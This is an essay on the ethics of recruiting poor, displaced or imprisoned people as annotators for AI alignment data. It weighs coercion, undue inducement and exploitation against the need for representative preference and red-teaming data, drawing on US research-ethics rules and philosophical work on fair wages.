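# Consent and coercion when correcting underrepresentation in alignment data

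## Alignment data, its gaps, and what is meant by consent and coercion

Alignment data are the human judgments that developers use to train or test an AI model's behaviour. The people who supply them, called annotators, may pick the better of two chatbot answers, try to make the chatbot write something vile, or grade its finished work. Developers turn thousands of these judgments into a measure of how the model ought to behave. Some annotators are employees and others are contractors or pieceworkers, often hired through data vendors, which recruit and manage annotators for AI developers.

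The annotators that developers have publicly described are not a representative sample of the people their models affect. The obvious remedy is to recruit from the missing groups, but some members of those groups are poor, displaced, imprisoned or dependent on one platform for their income, which can make it hard to turn down a bad offer or hold out for a better one. This raises the worry that developers can get more representative data only by accepting weaker consent.

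### How a judgment reaches the model

The dominant way of training on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026) divides it into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, annotators rank possible answers by some criterion, such as harmlessness. If several people ranked the same answers, the developer then combines their rankings, perhaps by majority. Next, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that scores any possible answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Both approaches start from preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a person judged better.

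Suppose a user writes that her widowed father can no longer live alone and asks what to do. One answer compares care homes and their costs. The other explains how she and her brothers could share the work of having him live with them. Two annotators understand both answers correctly but prefer different ones. One picks the care homes because that answer gives the user concrete choices. The other picks the family plan because they think sending a father away is not a decent first suggestion.

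Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, would call this a difference in preference criteria. They re-annotated part of a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and studied the examples with the least agreement. They attributed 29% of the disagreement to different criteria, 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, and 28% to the subjectivity of the question. Some of the dataset's labels were clear mistakes. For example, when a user asked for date ideas other than board games, the original annotator chose the answer that kept discussing board games.

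A preference dataset records mistakes and moral disagreements in the same form, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for the reward model, sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are their scores. If nine annotators in ten prefer A, the best fit puts A's score about 2.2 points above B's (the natural logarithm of 9). Training for high scores then pushes the chatbot towards A for every user, including those who agree with the tenth annotator. That annotator's vote narrows the gap but doesn't change which answer scores higher, so a group can be present among the annotators without changing which answers the chatbot learns to favour. A group is underrepresented when its share of annotators is too small for anyone to measure its judgments or for those judgments to affect the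 model, and even a share that matches the census may be too small.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If the paper is right, recruiting a missing group may add noise instead of that group's views, unless the developer also asks better questions.

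Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output so that developers can find and fix the fault. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which annotators held open-ended conversations with an assistant and tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn the assistant gave two replies and the annotator picked the *more* harmful one. The 38,961 attacks therefore also produced preference data, and Anthropic used some of them to train a model that scores harmlessness.

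Developers use similar judgments as evaluation data, to test a model rather than train it. Annotators' judgments always partly reflect their instructions, which may differ between training and evaluation. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

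### Who has supplied the data

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers wrote that where people might disagree about good behaviour, a model's labellers should include members of the groups it affects. The 21 of their own labellers who answered a survey were more likely to be White and American, though 30% were Filipino.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% (about four people) were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. About nine in ten had a degree, and none was over 64. Annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. But because of cost, most comparisons went to only one annotator, so a disagreement like the one about the widowed father would usually have gone unnoticed.

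Anthropic's American red team had 324 members, of whom 115 completed a demographic survey. Of those, 94 were White, 10 were Black and one was Hispanic. Ganguli and colleagues note that White workers were slightly overrepresented and that 66% of workers had a college degree, compared with 32.9% of the population. The underrepresentation of Hispanic people looks like the wider gap, since they make up nearly a fifth of the US population. The same 115 people seem to appear in Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as well, so the two papers are not independent evidence. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly reflects a smaller group than the full team.

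*LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on its dialogue model, reports that White people made up 62% of the respondents who collected conversations and 41% of the US crowdworkers who rated safety. It acknowledges that the crowdworkers might not fully reflect the model's users.

Later research projects have improved representation in some respects. In *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study, 24.3% of participants were Black and 12.8% Hispanic, but all participants lived in the United States, "for logistical reasons". Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) went furthest in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, with 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, but their sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

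Commercial developers' current practices are harder to establish. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, for ten kinds of information. Almost all the details about who the annotators were come from papers published in 2022. Chalkidis accepts that commercial secrecy may partly explain the lack of newer details, but gives more weight to other causes: developers have shifted their attention to reasoning and agents, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and models now generate much of the training data.

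In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), Anthropic promises to use only data platforms that share its belief in fair pay and keep safe workplace practices "regardless of location". As reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that compares company policies, the passage covers the workers' tasks and conditions but gives no figures for their number, nationality, age or ethnicity. Anthropic had included a similar paragraph in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4. Outsiders cannot tell from such statements whether the gaps of 2022 have closed, widened or moved.

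### What the annotators are there to do

How much a gap matters depends on why the developer asked people. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which developers seldom state and often mix.

An annotator may *extend* the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide. InstructGPT is the clear example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them, with a soft cutoff at 75%. For Coyne, a complaint about representation is misplaced under this role, because the best annotator is whoever best imitates the designers. The only reason to look for annotators in a refugee camp would then be lower cost.

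An annotator may instead supply *evidence*, and the choice of sample then depends on what the evidence is about. To learn what a community finds offensive, a developer would by default sample annotators in proportion to the community's makeup, as in an opinion poll. Range matters more than proportion when the developer wants to learn what actually harms people, because those who suffer a harm are often the only ones who can foresee it. A few annotators positioned to foresee a harm could be more useful for this purpose than a hundred average ones.

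That second use of evidence is the strongest practical case for seeking out people at the margins, but it also burdens them, because red-teamers have to imitate abuse as well as read it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study of red-teamers who are themselves targets of stereotypes, asks who benefits from including them and notes that there is little psychological research on red-teamers.

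Annotators may instead hold *authority*, meaning that their judgment binds the designers because of who the annotators are, even if the designers think it mistaken. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". No single annotator could claim this authority, but a group might if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound. The group's right to decide then comes from representation, so dropping an annotator for disagreeing with the others would defeat the purpose.

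Weak consent harms some of these roles more than others. A frightened or desperate annotator can still imitate the designers' policy accurately and report truthfully that a sentence is a slur. But an annotator who expects to lose the work for giving an unwelcome answer is a poor legislator. Coyne considers the related objection that annotators cannot have authority over designers they answer to. Coyne replies that an organisation can set up a body and then leave it to act independently, as governments do with independent agencies. This reply works for an agency whose members have secure posts, but pieceworkers whom a vendor can drop at any time lack that independence, however representative they are.

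### Consent, coercion, inducement, exploitation

*Informed consent* is voluntary agreement by someone who understands the task, its risks and its use. Ganguli and colleagues worked towards it by warning annotators about sensitive content before the work began, encouraging them to choose topics within their own tolerance, and letting them decide after each set of five conversations whether to do more. A vendor would not have informed consent if it advertised "chat review" and let new workers discover on their first shift that the chats describe child abuse.

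*Coercion* is getting agreement by threatening to make someone worse off than they are entitled to be. A vendor coerces a translator if it holds back last week's wages until she takes on a red-teaming job, because she has already earned that money. If it only tells her that red-teaming is all the work it has left, her options may be just as bad, but this isn't coercion because the vendor hasn't threatened to withhold anything she is entitled to.

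*Undue inducement* occurs when an offer is so attractive that it distorts a person's judgment of the risks. For example, a vendor might pay five times the usual rate for writing violent abuse, and a man with a history of trauma might click past the warning because he can think only of the rent. High pay alone is not undue inducement, since another annotator might read the same warning, judge the risk soberly and accept the work.

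*Exploitation* is taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, even if that person agrees and gains. A vendor might explain everything, threaten nobody and cloud nobody's judgment, yet pay minority-language speakers in a camp a tenth of what it pays elsewhere for the same task because it knows they have no other work. Raising the rate would resolve this complaint but might lead to one about undue inducement. Philosophers disagree about whether an offer can wrong people if it leaves them better off.

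These cases depend on the annotator's *outside option*, their best alternative to accepting. An annotator with a poor outside option usually has little *bargaining power*, which is the ability to get better terms by refusing or threatening to leave.

Belonging to an underrepresented group is different from having little bargaining power, though some people are in both positions. Bangladeshis are about 2% of the world's people but were 22% of the InstructGPT respondents, so they were overrepresented by headcount, whatever their other options were. That survey had no respondents aged 65 or over, and Anthropic's 115 respondents included only two, yet a retired American on a good pension can easily decline any annotation task. Displaced speakers of a language with few annotators may well be both underrepresented and short of bargaining power. *Targeted recruitment*, which means seeking annotators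 because they belong to a particular group, raises a special problem of consent for these speakers but not for the pensioner.

### Four claims inside the tradeoff

The supposed tradeoff between representation and consent holds for a particular group only if four claims are all true of that group.

1. *Missing groups change the data and the model.* Ouyang and colleagues expected some labels to depend on their contractors' beliefs, culture and personal history. Even where groups do label differently, the difference has to survive the combining of judgments and the training that follows.

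2. *Correcting the gap requires recruiting the group's members.* A developer might instead give more weight to the few members it already has, ask outsiders to predict the group's views, or have a model stand in for it. OpenAI used a substitute of its own for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that for legal reasons they could not hire contractors by demographic criteria, so they asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

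3. *Those recruits are less able to refuse or bargain.* This is a claim about the individuals whom a vendor actually reaches, and they may be better off than their group as a whole. A graduate with a laptop in a poor country is a different case from a prisoner in a rich one.

4. *Existing safeguards do not remove the problem.* The safeguards include consent forms, ethics review, minimum rates of pay and labour law. Kirk and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, obtained informed consent and paid £9 an hour, and they still assembled a far broader group than the early company projects did. But they recruited English speakers who had already signed up to Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and their success is weak evidence about people whom no such platform reaches.

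## Whether paid work offered to people with few options can wrong them

A woman who fled a civil war lives in a camp where the only paid work is in the kitchen, at $2 an hour. A data vendor offers her $6 an hour to rate hateful posts in her language, which few annotators speak. Many of the posts attack people like her. The vendor describes the work honestly, and she can stop whenever she likes. She accepts and is glad of the money. Philosophers have debated similar offers, mainly in sweatshops and drug trials, and they disagree about whether anyone wrongs the person who accepts.

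### Threats, offers and what the vendor owes her

On the standard account of coercion, which owes much to the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, the vendor has not coerced her. In *Payment for research participation*, Wertheimer and Miller (2008) argue that an offer of benefit can never be coercion. In their view, coercion invalidates consent only if one party proposes to violate the other's rights or break an obligation to them, and the other has no reasonable alternative to giving in.

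*How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett, 2019) compares a robber who demands a victim's money or his life with a surgeon who tells a patient with appendicitis that he will probably die without an operation. The patient's alternative is as bad as the victim's, but his consent is still valid because the surgeon isn't threatening to violate his rights. A vendor who offers paid work to a woman with few options resembles the surgeon, because if she refuses, she loses only an offer to which she had no prior claim.

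The offer would become a threat if the aid agency that feeds the camp ran the project and cut the rations of anyone who declined, because the agency already owes them that food. The worker's own government may also be violating her rights, but on the standard account that wrong is the government's and doesn't turn the vendor's offer into a threat.

Many people who review or conduct research use the word "coercion" more loosely. In a 2012 survey that Millum and Garnett cite, 82% of respondents said payment is coercive if it makes people feel they have no reasonable alternative to taking part. 65% said it is coercive if it gets people to take part who otherwise would not, a standard that would make nearly every paid job coercive.

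### When a welcome wage is still unfair

Wertheimer did not think the absence of a threat settled whether an offer wrongs someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) uses the example of a lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water in the desert. The hiker consents and is much better off, but the seller has still taken unfair advantage. It is hard to say what price would have been fair.

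One natural idea is to split the gains. Suppose the vendor would pay up to $30 an hour before giving up on her language, and she would work for anything above the kitchen's $2. Each hour of work then creates $28 of gain. At a wage of $6, she gets $4 of it and the vendor gets $24. An even split would set the wage at $16. John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the wage *w* that maximises the product of the two gains, (*w* − 2)(30 − *w*), also gives $16 if a dollar is worth the same to both sides.

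But a dollar isn't worth the same to both. If the job lets her feed her children, she may gain far more from it than the vendor does, just as the hiker gets nearly all the benefit of the water sale. A rule of equal gains would then absurdly make her the exploiter. The formula also lets the vendor pay her less when her other options are worse. If the kitchen closed and her alternative fell to zero, the "fair" wage would drop from $16 to $15.

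Wertheimer's own test compares the wage with the price that a competitive market would set if neither side lacked information or faced undue pressure. Few current annotators speak her language, so several vendors bidding for them would probably push the wage well above $6. But thousands of people in the camp may speak it, and if they could all apply, the wage might fall below $6. The vendor would then pass the test unless the applicants' hunger counts as undue pressure, and much of the argument is about whether it does.

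Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder look instead at whether the worker's basic needs are met. This test suits a full-time job better than piecework. If a vendor has only three hours of posts a week, it is hard to believe the vendor must pay enough for those hours to support a family. Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation requires an earlier injustice that lowered the worker's pay. His account could cover a woman driven from her home by a militia but not one driven out by a flood, even if both did the same work at the same rate. Robert Goodin thinks the source of someone's weakness makes no difference, which seems closer to how most people would judge the two women's cases.

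Benjamin Ferguson adds that someone exploits another person only if they believe, or are negligent in failing to believe, that their gains wrong that person. A developer that buys ratings from a vendor and never asks what the annotators earn would probably meet this condition through negligence, since it could easily have asked.

### Whether a bad offer can be worse than none

Suppose $6 is unfair. The vendor can reply that it might have hired nobody in the camp, that nobody would have complained, and that paying her too little cannot be worse than paying her nothing. Wertheimer named this reply the *non-worseness claim*, though he rejected it. Stated carefully, the claim is that a deal cannot be worse than no deal if the party making the offer has a right not to deal at all, both sides benefit, both consent, and nobody else is made worse off.

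Matt Zwolinski, who has defended sweatshops on similar grounds, asks why someone who helps a little should have duties that people who do nothing don't have. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, replies that the nonworseness claim confuses the question of which outcome is better with the question of whether the vendor acts rightly. Most people would agree that the woman is better off with the job. But a surgeon who kills one patient to save five others may also produce the better outcome and still act wrongly.

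The vendor and a regulator also have different choices. The vendor can choose $16, while a regulator may be able to choose only between $6 and a ban. Faraci therefore defends the view that an employer can act wrongly in offering such a wage even though outsiders should do nothing that would make the employer withdraw it. Faraci assumes, for the sake of argument, that any intervention would lead the employer to withdraw the offer. In practice, this is a guess about how the vendor would respond. A sweatshop owner can look for cheap labour in another country, but a vendor that needs this particular language has fewer places to find workers. However, the developer can always drop the language and keep its unrepresentative data.

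*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* provides a further argument for the vendor's side. If valid consent makes an act permissible, and consent is valid in many textbook cases of exploitation, then many of those cases are not wrong. The argument's weak point is how much the worker's consent covers. She agreed to do the work for $6, so the vendor doesn't wrong her by letting her start. It is less clear that her agreement also justifies offering so little, since $6 was the only price she could agree to.

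Two conditions of the non-worseness claim look doubtful for alignment data. Her ratings may shape a model in ways that harm other speakers of her language. And the developer may have no right to ignore those speakers if it releases a model that affects them. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians suggests that the puzzle may show that neglect is worse than people thought, rather than that exploitation is better. On that reading, the developers that never recruited in the camp are also open to blame.

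### Poverty as the source of the pressure

The arguments so far concern what the vendor adds, with the camp taken as given. Fisher (2013), in *Expanding the Frame of Voluntariness in Informed Consent*, objects to looking at participation this way. Fisher uses the term *structural coercion* for the ways social, economic and political conditions compel people to enrol in clinical research. The evidence for it comes more from patterns across many studies than from any one agreement.

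In *Over-represented as volunteers, underrepresented as patients*, Mulinari, Schreiber and colleagues examined 429 early-stage US drug trials. They found that racial and ethnic minorities were overrepresented among healthy volunteers, who take on risk with no prospect of treatment and often for money, and underrepresented among patients who might benefit. Something similar could happen with alignment data if a vendor raised the share of refugees among its annotators by hiring them to label hateful posts, while the finished chatbot still served refugees badly.

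Structural coercion seems too broad a test of whether one person's consent is valid. Living in the camp puts her under the same pressure whether the vendor pays $6 or $60, and it pushes her towards work in the kitchen as well. If that pressure invalidated her consent, she could not validly agree to any job, and a cautious vendor would hire somebody better off. The idea works better as a complaint about who ends up doing the worst work, and about an industry that relies on those people having nowhere else to go.

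Millum and Garnett take a position in between. They accept that an offer of payment normally leaves consent valid, but argue that it can still involve what they call *coercion as subjection*, meaning that one person has to serve another's purposes. It has three conditions:

- She takes the job because it is her only way to avoid something she finds unacceptable, such as continued destitution.
- The vendor got her to take it by helping to make it her only way out. Before the offer she had no way out, and afterwards she has exactly one.
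- The vendor's reasons for wanting her to take it are not all reasons that move her too.

Under the first condition, if the kitchen job at $2 an hour is bearable, she has an acceptable alternative and the vendor is not subjecting her to its will. Millum and Garnett use the same reasoning to conclude that a study paying US students $5,000 to catch influenza is not coercive in this sense, since most students can turn the money down without disaster.

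Under the third condition, the recruiter's purpose matters in targeted recruitment. A rater may badly want people to stop posting threats against her community. If the developer wants her ratings for the same reason, their purposes partly coincide and the subjection is milder. A vendor interested mainly in its fee shares less of her purpose, so the subjection is greater even if the task is identical.

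Subjection in this sense is a harm to weigh against the benefits, but it doesn't automatically make the offer wrong. Millum and Garnett describe a study that gives HIV treatment to patients who cannot get it elsewhere. Many of the patients don't care about the research and have no real choice, but the study is clearly permissible because it keeps them alive.

A sceptic could say that this describes most badly needed jobs, since a hotel cleaner rarely shares the hotel's aims. Millum and Garnett can accept that, but their argument then depends on the reader agreeing that subjection is a harm separate from poverty and low pay. This matters in practice when the recruiter has little to gain. A small charity building a dataset in a worker's language might pay her very little without taking an unfair share of the gains, because there is little to share. The charity would not be exploiting her, but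 it could still be subjecting her to its purposes without adequate compensation.

### Why the remedies conflict

Raising her wage to $20 would answer most complaints about exploitation but alarm anyone worried about undue inducement. Millum and Garnett open with a similar case, in which researchers offer $100 to people living on less than a dollar a day for joining a trial that is not excessively risky. The chair of the local ethics committee considers the sum coercive, so the committee will approve the trial only if the team cuts the payment dramatically.

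Lamkin and Elliott (2018) describe this preference for low pay as the dominant view among ethicists writing about medical research. Combined with a demand for fair pay, it can leave no acceptable wage, because the lowest fair rate may be higher than the highest rate a cautious committee would allow. This is most likely for the poorest people, because a sum that is ordinary pay elsewhere is enormous to them. If pay is capped, the vendor keeps the money it saves unless it spends it on the annotators in some other way.

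Cutting a worker's pay would not make the offer less coercive. On the standard account it was never coercive, and on Millum and Garnett's account the danger comes from how bad her alternative is. Someone desperate enough to do degrading work for a dollar a day is no freer than someone who would hold out for $100. Millum and Garnett suggest raising payment to compensate for the subjection, or recruiting people who share the project's aims. A recruiter could also look for people with acceptable alternatives, but this withholds the money from those who need it most. In a displaced language community, it might also mean hearing only from members who left early.

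The conflict is smaller under Wertheimer and Miller's definition of undue inducement, which covers only offers that predictably make people decide irrationally by their own settled values. A woman who considers how the posts will affect her sleep and decides that $20 an hour is worth it has not decided irrationally in this sense. If the work is too harmful at $20, it is also too harmful at $6, and the vendor should reduce her exposure instead of her pay. *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* argues that money rarely has undue influence on people able to consent, and that underpayment is the more common and more serious problem.

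High pay gives people a reason to hide things. Millum and Garnett mention the worry that large payments tempt people to enter trials they don't qualify for. At $20 an hour, an annotator might claim a dialect she barely speaks or hide that the posts are making her ill. A language test and paid time away from the worst material would address these problems more directly than a lower wage.

### Being asked to explain, and to answer for others

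The vendor wants this woman partly because of who she is, and that can wrong her in ways a fair wage might not fix. In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain (2016) describes how privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about the oppression they face. The work is typically unpaid and draining, and it takes time from other things. The person asked is also in a double bind, because she must either do the explaining or be seen as hostile for refusing. If she does explain, her listeners often doubt her or do nothing with what she tells them.

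Paid rating lacks one central feature of epistemic exploitation, since the vendor pays. Berenstain also allows that people can freely choose to explain their oppression to outsiders. Other features could easily return. Suppose an annotator has to justify each "hateful" label, and a reviewer who doesn't speak the language marks her down whenever the reason seems thin. She then has to prove the insult to someone who is sceptical by default, and she may lose the work if she stops explaining. Berenstain argues that explaining is also harder for the person who lives with the oppression, because she has to deal with the distress before she can begin. Paying her the same $6 as an annotator whom the posts don't target would therefore mean giving her the same pay for a heavier burden.

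The work can also affect people who never see the consent form. The annotator can validly agree to read the posts and bear the risk to herself, but she can't agree on behalf of everyone else who speaks her language, because they never chose her to represent them. Suppose the developer hires only her and two relatives, and they label as hateful a word that another faction in the war uses as its ordinary name. The model may then start removing that faction's posts.

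Individual consent gives the group no way to refuse. If one woman in a camp turns the job down because she suspects the police will use the model, the vendor can ask the woman in the next tent. The vendor needs only one person to accept, and in a poor camp somebody almost certainly will. Asking a camp committee first would give the group some say, but the committee might not represent women or minorities within the camp.

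### Exclusion and the wish to be left out

A model trained without her language may miss threats against her community or flag ordinary jokes, and these errors would harm people who never had the chance to annotate. This is the case for including it, and critics of facial recognition made a similar argument. Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, recounts that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that facial recognition software trained mostly on light-skinned faces worked less well on darker ones. Microsoft then announced improvements, and IBM released a large dataset of faces balanced by skin tone, gender and age.

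Some of the people such datasets would include did not want to be included. Hassein, a programmer who opposes police and prisons, supports reducing bias in the abstract but asks in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) "whose interests would truly be served" by systems that reliably identify Black people. Baltimore police had used facial recognition to identify participants in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein argues that if the police are the main users, being hard to recognise is a temporary advantage, and that Black people could demand a ban on police use instead of better accuracy.

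Hoffmann generalises the complaint, arguing that when companies treat every harm as a failure of inclusion, the answer is always to collect more data and try again, and hardly anyone says "no". People from the missing groups can accept the terms or withdraw, but not set them. *Fitting the description* (2020), another critique of facial recognition, argues that researchers should ask whether some systems should exist at all before trying to improve them. Buolamwini has since called for "biometric rights" over faces and voices in The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023).

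Neither these critics nor the woman in the camp can speak for every member of a group, and some members will reasonably want the product to work for them. The argument for staying out of the data also depends on what a system does without them. People whose faces the software fails to detect are somewhat protected from it. But a moderation model with no annotators from the woman's language may still moderate posts in that language, only less accurately, so staying out would not keep her neighbours' posts from being moderated.

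Her ratings could be dangerous in another way, because a model that understands insults in her language can also help anyone who wants to monitor the people who speak it. She might gladly help a platform remove threats but refuse to help the government she fled. The vendor can promise her that only the platform will use the ratings, but she has no way to check from the camp.

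## What research-ethics rules say and why many annotators fall outside them

If a federally funded university had offered the woman in the camp the same work as part of a study, an ethics review board would probably have examined the offer before she saw it. The board could have asked why the university was recruiting in a camp and who else would get her ratings. The United States built this system after medical researchers exploited people who could not easily refuse. But leaving such people out of research to protect them meant that doctors later knew too little about how to treat them.

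### Protection first, then inclusion

From 1932 to 1972, researchers in the Tuskegee study watched syphilis progress in 399 poor Black men they had recruited with a false promise of free healthcare. They withheld treatment even after an effective one became available. The outcry pushed American universities to formalise research ethics, as Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) recount in *Beyond Fair Pay*, a paper on the ethics of crowdsourced language data.

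In 1974 Congress created a national commission to set out the principles for research on people. The *Belmont Report* (1979), which the commission wrote and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes, rests on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the best balance of benefits over risks. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions while protecting those whose autonomy is diminished, and these duties can conflict. For example, barring prisoners from volunteering for research denies them a choice, but prison conditions may subtly pressure them to volunteer. The commission called this a dilemma and left it to case-by-case judgment.

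Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission warned against choosing groups for "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability" instead of for reasons related to the problem under study. By this test, targeted recruitment can look better than ordinary outsourcing. A vendor that goes to the camp because it needs the woman's language has a reason related to the problem, unlike one that goes there to get English street signs labelled at $2 an hour.

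The commission also held that risky research offering no treatment should recruit less burdened people first, unless it concerns the burdened group's own condition. Suppose a shopkeeper who speaks the woman's language has settled safely abroad and can rate most of the posts just as well. The vendor should then ask him first, and would need people in the camp only for what he cannot know, such as insults that have spread since he left.

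The commission defined coercion as requiring "an overt threat of harm", which closely matches the standard philosophical account. It defined undue influence as getting compliance through an excessive or improper reward, and added that an ordinarily acceptable inducement may become undue when the person is especially vulnerable. A cautious board can read that addition as a reason to hold down pay for the poorest participants.

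The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, gives these principles legal force. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board may approve a study only if the selection of subjects is "equitable". Researchers must seek consent in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence", and the study must include additional safeguards if participants are likely to be vulnerable to either. The rule's examples include prisoners and "economically or educationally disadvantaged persons", so the woman in the camp would almost certainly count. But the rule neither defines coercion nor specifies the safeguards, which leaves much to the board's judgment.

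Even if the rules covered every annotator, some problems would remain. Researchers must tell participants that they can stop at any time without losing benefits to which they are "otherwise entitled". A pieceworker usually isn't entitled to next week's tasks, so a vendor could stop sending her any and still keep this promise. The review board must also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. It therefore couldn't consider the harm done if the finished model removed a rival faction's posts because of how she labelled a word, although that harm may be the main reason her neighbours would object to the project.

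### Stricter limits in prisons

HHS goes further for prisoners in *Common Rule Subpart C*. The board must include a prisoner or someone qualified to represent prisoners. It must check that volunteers outside prison would accept the same risks, and that parole boards will ignore participation. It must also compare what the study offers with ordinary prison life, including the food and the chance to earn money. If the advantages are so great that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks, the board cannot approve the study. Researchers can therefore safely offer less in prisons with worse conditions. Where prison jobs pay 50 cents an hour, $10 an hour for rating chatbot answers might fail this test, even though many people outside would consider it poor pay.

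HHS also limits research on prisoners to four subjects, apart from a narrow waiver for epidemiology: incarceration and criminal behaviour, prisons as institutions, problems that particularly affect prisoners, and practices likely to improve the participants' health or well-being. Having prisoners rank answers for a general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit comfortably into any of these categories, though a low-risk study of how well chatbots answer prisoners' questions about prison life might. The limits therefore make it hard to use prisoners as a convenient workforce, but leave some room for research that asks them about their lives as prisoners.

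However, Subpart C applies only to research that HHS conducts or supports, and few other federal agencies had adopted it when the National Academies published *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007). The Food and Drug Administration tried to introduce nearly identical rules for the research it regulates, but prisoners who wanted to take part in research sued, and the agency ended up without comparable protections. Subpart C also would not have covered the Finnish prisoners who have labelled data for AI companies, because HHS had no part in that work.

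### Making inclusion a duty

*Inclusion of women and minorities in clinical research*, a section of the U.S. Code that Congress enacted in 1993, requires the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to ensure that the clinical research the agency conducts or funds includes women and members of minority groups. The law allows exceptions, for example where inclusion would be inappropriate for the participants' health or the purpose of the research. A clinical trial that includes these groups must also allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects them differently, so including only a few members of each group isn't enough.

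Researchers may not leave these groups out of a clinical trial because of cost. In other clinical research, they may consider cost only if they have, or are getting, data of comparable quality by other means. No such law covers alignment data. If one did, a developer could not leave out a language because its speakers were expensive to reach, unless it had equally good data about them from another source.

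Congress pursued inclusion without relaxing the consent rules. Participants in NIH-funded trials are still human subjects under the Common Rule, so American medical researchers have had to pursue both inclusion and voluntary consent for three decades. A legal system can therefore require both, though researchers may not achieve both. Mulinari and colleagues found uneven enrolment in early drug trials, which suggests that inclusion, at least, remains incomplete.

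International guidance has moved in the same direction. In Guideline 15 of its 2016 ethical guidelines, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) calls for specific protections for vulnerable people but discourages treating whole classes of people as vulnerable. It focuses instead on the features of a person's situation that expose them to harm. By this standard, the woman's refugee status would not settle whether she can consent freely, and it would be less informative than the fact that her only other work is in the camp kitchen.

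The World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki, its ethical code for medical research, in 2024. People it consulted complained that excluding vulnerable groups by default had left "enormous gaps in medical knowledge", according to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*. Researchers must now weigh the harms of excluding such groups against those of including them. The research must also respond to the group's health needs and priorities, and the group must stand to benefit from the results. By analogy, a project that had refugees label hateful posts would be easier to justify if the resulting moderation system worked in their language than if the developer only sold it elsewhere.

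Inclusion can become a burden when many projects recruit the same few people. PREPARED, a European research-ethics project that followed the revision, argued for sparing people in hardship "fleeting visits by a procession of researchers". A camp with many speakers of a rare language could easily attract such visits once several vendors need the same data.

### Information from a person and information about her

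These American protections apply only to people who count as human subjects. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information. The researcher must either collect this information by interacting with or intervening on the person and use or analyse it, or handle private information that identifies the person. The person need not be the topic of the study. If a researcher takes the blood pressure of 200 patients to learn whether a drug works, each reading is still information about a patient.

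In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) argue that although annotators interact with researchers and provide information that researchers use, in many projects that information is not about the annotators. They note that some research teams have hired crowdworkers to highlight the words that justify a label, while other teams have done the highlighting themselves. They reason that because the activity is the same, either both the workers and the researchers are human subjects or neither are.

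Researchers who label their own data are building an instrument for the study, much as a chemist prepares a solution, and don't seem to be experimenting on themselves. If producing useful information were enough to make someone a research subject, every member of a medical research team would be one, which Kaushik and colleagues consider absurd. They conclude that hired annotators are additional workers for the research team, and that employment and workplace-safety rules should protect them.

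This works well for grammar. Suppose an annotator marks the verbs in a sentence. Any competent speaker, including the researcher, would mark the same words, and the result describes the sentence.

Ranking answers is harder to classify. Suppose the annotator chooses between the care-home and family-care answers about the widowed father. If the developer has given her a policy to apply, a researcher could apply it instead, so the symmetry holds. But if the developer wants to know which answer she finds more decent, the researcher can't take her place. Her choice is then information about her, much like a reply in an opinion poll. In Coyne's terms, an annotator is probably not a human subject if she extends the designers' judgment, but probably is if she supplies evidence of her own values, even though the resulting datasets could look identical.

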